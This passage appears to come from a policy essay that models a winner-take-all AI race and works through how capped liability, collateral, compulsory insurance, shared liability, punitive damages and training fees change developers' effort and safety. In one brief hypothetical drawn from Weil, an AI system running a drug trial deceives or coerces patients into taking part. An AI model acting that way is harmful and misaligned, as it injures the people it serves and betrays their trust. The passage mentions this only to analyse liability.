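Shavell's model doesn't include a race, so the contest figures below are new calculations. Aspen, Birch, Cedar and Elm again compete for $100 billion in the simple raffle. Each has $20 billion in other assets left after paying for the race. The winner's system has a 10% chance of causing $500 billion of harm.

The winner's expected liability would be $50 billion if it could pay in full, but it pays only the smaller of the damages and its assets. Its assets include the prize only if the harm doesn't destroy it. A court could take $120 billion from a winner that keeps its customers after a disaster, but only $20 billion from one whose business collapses.

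| | Average value of winning | Effort per developer |
|---|---|---|
| Prize survives, no liability | $100 billion | $18.75 billion |
| Prize survives, winner pays everything it owes | $50 billion | $9.4 billion |
| Prize survives, winner pays what it can | $88 billion | $16.5 billion |
| Harm destroys the prize, no liability | $90 billion | $16.9 billion |
| Harm destroys the prize, winner pays everything it owes | $40 billion | $7.5 billion |
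| Harm destroys the prize, winner pays what it can | $88 billion | $16.5 billion |

Effort is $16.5 billion in both capped cases because the winner ends up with nothing after a disaster. Liability lowers effort by 12% when the prize survives, but by only a further 2% when the harm destroys the prize, because that risk already makes the developers hold back a little. Liability therefore adds the least restraint for the largest disasters, since their harm exceeds the winner's assets by the most and is also the most likely to ruin its business.

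Raising the damages doesn't help. At $5 trillion, effort would still be $16.5 billion.

The cap also allows some races that full liability would stop. If the chance of disaster were 30%, expected harm would be $150 billion, more than the prize, and no developer liable for all of it would compete. With the cap, each developer would still spend $12 billion. Capped liability alone would end the race only if the chance of disaster reached 83%.

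Liability can even speed up the race slightly if developers fund their effort with money that victims could otherwise have claimed. Each of the four developers has a 2.5% chance of winning and then causing a disaster, in which case it loses whatever it hasn't already spent. A dollar of effort therefore costs it only 97.5 cents on average. If the race uses up nearly all of a developer's money and a disaster would destroy the prize, effort is about $17.3 billion with liability and $16.9 billion without it.

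### Rich and poor developers

Suppose only Birch and Elm are racing, for the same $100 billion prize, and Birch has $400 billion in other assets while Elm has none. Birch can pay the full $500 billion, so it expects to lose $50 billion if it wins. Elm can pay only the $100 billion prize, so it expects to lose $10 billion if it wins. Without liability each would win half the time, but with it Elm wins 64% of the time. The cap favors the developer from which victims can recover the least.

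Real developers also differ in their ability to pay. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout, who works for an AI insurer, asked which companies could survive a sudden $20 billion liability. Judging by their finances in 2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, while start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably couldn't. OpenAI and Anthropic might have been able to raise the money, provided the disaster didn't frighten off their investors.

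Trout concluded that judgment-proofness isn't the industry's main problem, though he had expected it to be. He thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. The response is also modest in the contest model, where putting another $80 billion at stake, at a 10% risk, would lower effort from $16.5 billion to $15 billion. Trout also objects that the standard model ignores future profits. Counting the prize among the winner's assets partly answers that objection, but not for a founder who wants to win for reasons other than money.

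### Less reason to take care

A winner with $120 billion to lose gains nothing by making a disaster less severe unless it can bring the damages below $120 billion. Suppose a faster way of shutting down a runaway system would limit the harm to $250 billion. This would reduce expected harm by $25 billion, but the winner would still lose everything it owned in a disaster, so it would pay nothing for the improvement.

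The winner still gains from making a disaster less likely, but not enough. Halving the risk from 10% to 5% saves it $6 billion on average, compared with $25 billion if it could pay in full. How much this matters depends on the price of safety. If the winner can halve the risk repeatedly for $0.69 billion each time, it stops at a risk of 0.8%, instead of the 0.2% it would choose if it could pay in full. If each halving costs $6.9 billion, it stops at 8.3% instead of 2%.

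When a disaster would destroy the prize, the winner has a reason to be careful even without liability. If safety is cheap, it would cut the risk to 1% to protect the prize, and liability would lower that only to 0.8%. In the precipice model too, the winner has already lost the prize when the charge L falls due, so it can pay only from its other assets. With e = 1 and other assets worth a fifth of a success, L can't exceed 0.2 in practice, and the minimum safety level is 0.17, however large the award.

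These figures slightly understate how much care the winner takes. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, notes that precautions are cheaper for a firm that would lose everything in an accident, because the money it spends on them would otherwise go to victims. This effect is smaller when an accident is unlikely.

The cap reduces the incentive to take care by less under a negligence rule, because a developer that takes the required care owes nothing. Suppose a court requires the level of care that minimises safety spending plus expected harm. When safety is cheap, that care costs $3.9 billion. The winner would comply if it had at least $184 billion to lose, whereas under strict liability it would need $500 billion to take as much care. The winner in the example has only $120 billion, so it would choose to be negligent.

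### Collateral before release

A regulator could make the winner set money aside before releasing its system, to compensate victims if the system causes harm. If the winner sets aside its own $20 billion, the deduction from the prize doesn't change. The rule only stops the winner from spending or hiding money it would have owed anyway.

The deduction can increase only if the collateral includes new money. With another $380 billion from investors, the winner could pay the full $500 billion. Investors with a 10% chance of losing that $380 billion would charge $38 billion, which would raise the total deduction to $50 billion and lower effort to $9.4 billion. But if they charged the same price for a safe system as for a dangerous one, the winner would have no more reason to take care than before.

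The winner would also have to raise the money before it had earned the prize. Suppose only two of the four developers could raise an extra $100 billion each, and the other two dropped out because they could never release a system. The remaining two would each spend $19.5 billion, up from $16.5 billion, but total spending would fall from $66 billion to $39 billion.

Shavell finds a similar drawback in asset requirements, which shut out some firms that could pay for the expected harm but not the actual harm. The best requirement in his model is therefore always lower than the harm. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* uses collateral that a developer forfeits for releasing an uncertified system, and the developer would likewise have to find the money for it.

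### Compulsory insurance

An insurer can pay damages that the winner can't, and it charges for them in advance. Full cover for a 10% chance of owing $500 billion would cost $50 billion at a fair price, so the deduction would again equal the expected harm. The winner wouldn't buy this cover voluntarily, because without insurance it expects to lose only $12 billion. The other $38 billion of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on victims.

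A law could require the winner to buy insurance, but the winner has only $20 billion until the prize arrives. Shavell points out that a firm may be unable to afford a premium before an activity earns money, even when the activity is worth more than the harm it risks. The winner's $20 billion would buy $200 billion of cover. Buying that much would raise the deduction from $12 billion to $30 billion and lower effort to $13.1 billion.

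Even that much cover may not exist. Trout puts the limit of commercial insurance at about $20 billion for one company. With $20 billion of cover, the deduction would be $13.8 billion and effort would be $16.2 billion, barely less than with no insurance. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) describes a bounded maximum loss as one standard test of whether a risk is insurable. AI catastrophes may fail that test. Trout also expects existing policies to exclude war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure.

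The effect on safety depends on what the insurer can observe. If it can see how careful the winner is and price the cover accordingly, halving the risk cuts the premium on a full policy by $25 billion. With cheap safety, the winner would then reduce the risk to 0.2%. But precautions and premiums would together cost only $4.9 billion, so effort would be $17.8 billion, slightly below the $18.1 billion expected with the same cheap safety but no insurance.

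If the insurer can't see how careful the winner is, the premium becomes a fixed charge. Shavell shows that a fully insured injurer then takes no care, since the insurer pays for any accident. In the example, an insured winner that would keep its prize after a disaster would leave the risk at 10%, compared with 0.8% if it had no insurance. If a disaster would destroy the prize, the insured winner would still reduce the risk to 1%. Compulsory insurance could therefore make AI more dangerous if developers can hide from insurers how careful they are.

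In comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) argued that insurance probably wouldn't make companies pay for the harm they cause unless they were liable for it. But Geistfeld (2026) warns in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could leave potential victims worse off if it raised their cost of insuring against injury by more than the extra safety was worth.

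Some policymakers instead want insurance to speed up AI adoption. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposes ways to build an insurance market that would be "an accelerator, not a brake, on AI adoption". Cover for routine accidents could do that without changing the cap on catastrophic damages.

### Making rivals pay the rest

Another option is to collect the unpaid damages from other developers. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a proposal for "shared residual liability", under which frontier AI companies would jointly owe whatever catastrophic damages the responsible company couldn't pay. Each company would then have a reason to monitor the others.

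In the four-way race, this would increase compensation but weaken the deduction. After a disaster the winner would lose $120 billion and each of the three losers $20 billion, so victims would recover $180 billion instead of $120 billion. Losing the race would no longer protect a developer's other assets, so the gap between winning and losing would grow from $88 billion to $90 billion, and effort would rise slightly, from $16.5 billion to $16.9 billion.

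### Punitive damages after smaller accidents

The law professor Gabriel Weil would make developers pay for catastrophic risk while they still can. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes punitive damages when an AI system has caused a smaller harm related to a larger, uninsurable risk. In Weil's example, a system running a drug trial deceives or coerces patients into taking part. The patients who fall ill can sue, and the system's behaviour suggests that it might have done something much worse. If training and releasing it had created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, the developer would owe a millionth of the value of what extinction would destroy, spread across all such cases.

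In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for each plaintiff's award: N × (C<sub>P</sub>/C<sub>T</sub>) × (E<sub>P</sub>/E<sub>A</sub>). N is the expected harm for which courts could never collect damages. C<sub>P</sub> is the plaintiff's loss, and C<sub>T</sub> is the total expected harm from the system for which courts could collect damages. The last ratio increases the award when precautions against the plaintiff's injury would also do more than usual to prevent a catastrophe.

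Suppose the winner's system has a 50% chance of causing a $2 billion accident and a 10% chance of causing the $500 billion disaster, but never causes both, and neither would destroy the prize. The winner can pay $120 billion of the $500 billion, so N is 10% of the other $380 billion, or $38 billion. C<sub>T</sub> is 50% of $2 billion, or $1 billion. If the last ratio is 1, the punitive award after the small accident is $76 billion. The winner's total expected liability is then $51 billion, which equals the expected harm, and effort is $9.2 billion, down from $16.3 billion without punitive damages.

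The result depends on how courts measure C<sub>T</sub>. Weil suggests they could use the harm the system has actually done. Here that harm would be $2 billion instead of $1 billion, because courts would see only the cases in which the accident happened. The award would halve to $38 billion, expected liability would be $32 billion, and effort would be $12.8 billion.

The judgment-proof problem also returns if small accidents are rare. With a 10% chance of a small accident, the punitive award would have to be $380 billion, which the winner couldn't pay. In this example, the winner can afford the award only if a small accident is at least 32% likely. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, accepts that his proposal wouldn't work for catastrophes that are unlikely to be preceded by small accidents. He adds that winner-take-all races may create problems that liability doesn't fully address.

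A developer could also try to prevent the small accidents that serve as warnings without making the catastrophe any less likely. Eliminating those accidents would save the winner $39 billion on average. Weil acknowledges this danger and would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest further precautions against the smaller harm would also reduce the uninsurable risk.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) raises further objections to punitive damages of this kind. They would be unprecedented and might violate the US Constitution's guarantee of due process. Related smaller harms may be hard to find, and juries' estimates of the connection would vary widely. Developers might respond to an unpredictable charge by hiring better lawyers instead of making their systems safer.

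Writers on AI governance also disagree about how much to rely on liability. Weil (2024) wrote *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* in reply to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who think liability should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil's more recent framework, outlined in a talk announcement (Harvard College, 2026), combines punitive damages with strict liability and insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities.

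Trout proposes that the government charge developers a fee for each large training run, based on experts' estimates of the risk. The government has charged nuclear plants for similar protection, but based the fees on power output, which gave operators no reason to run a plant more safely. A fee based on risk would give AI developers a reason to act more safely.

Every developer that trained a large model would pay Trout's fee, including those that went on to lose the race, so it would work like a conduct penalty. If each of the four developers had to pay $38 billion to cover the damages that courts couldn't collect, in addition to ordinary liability, only one could enter and expect a profit. If two entered, each would expect to make just $22 billion before paying the fee.
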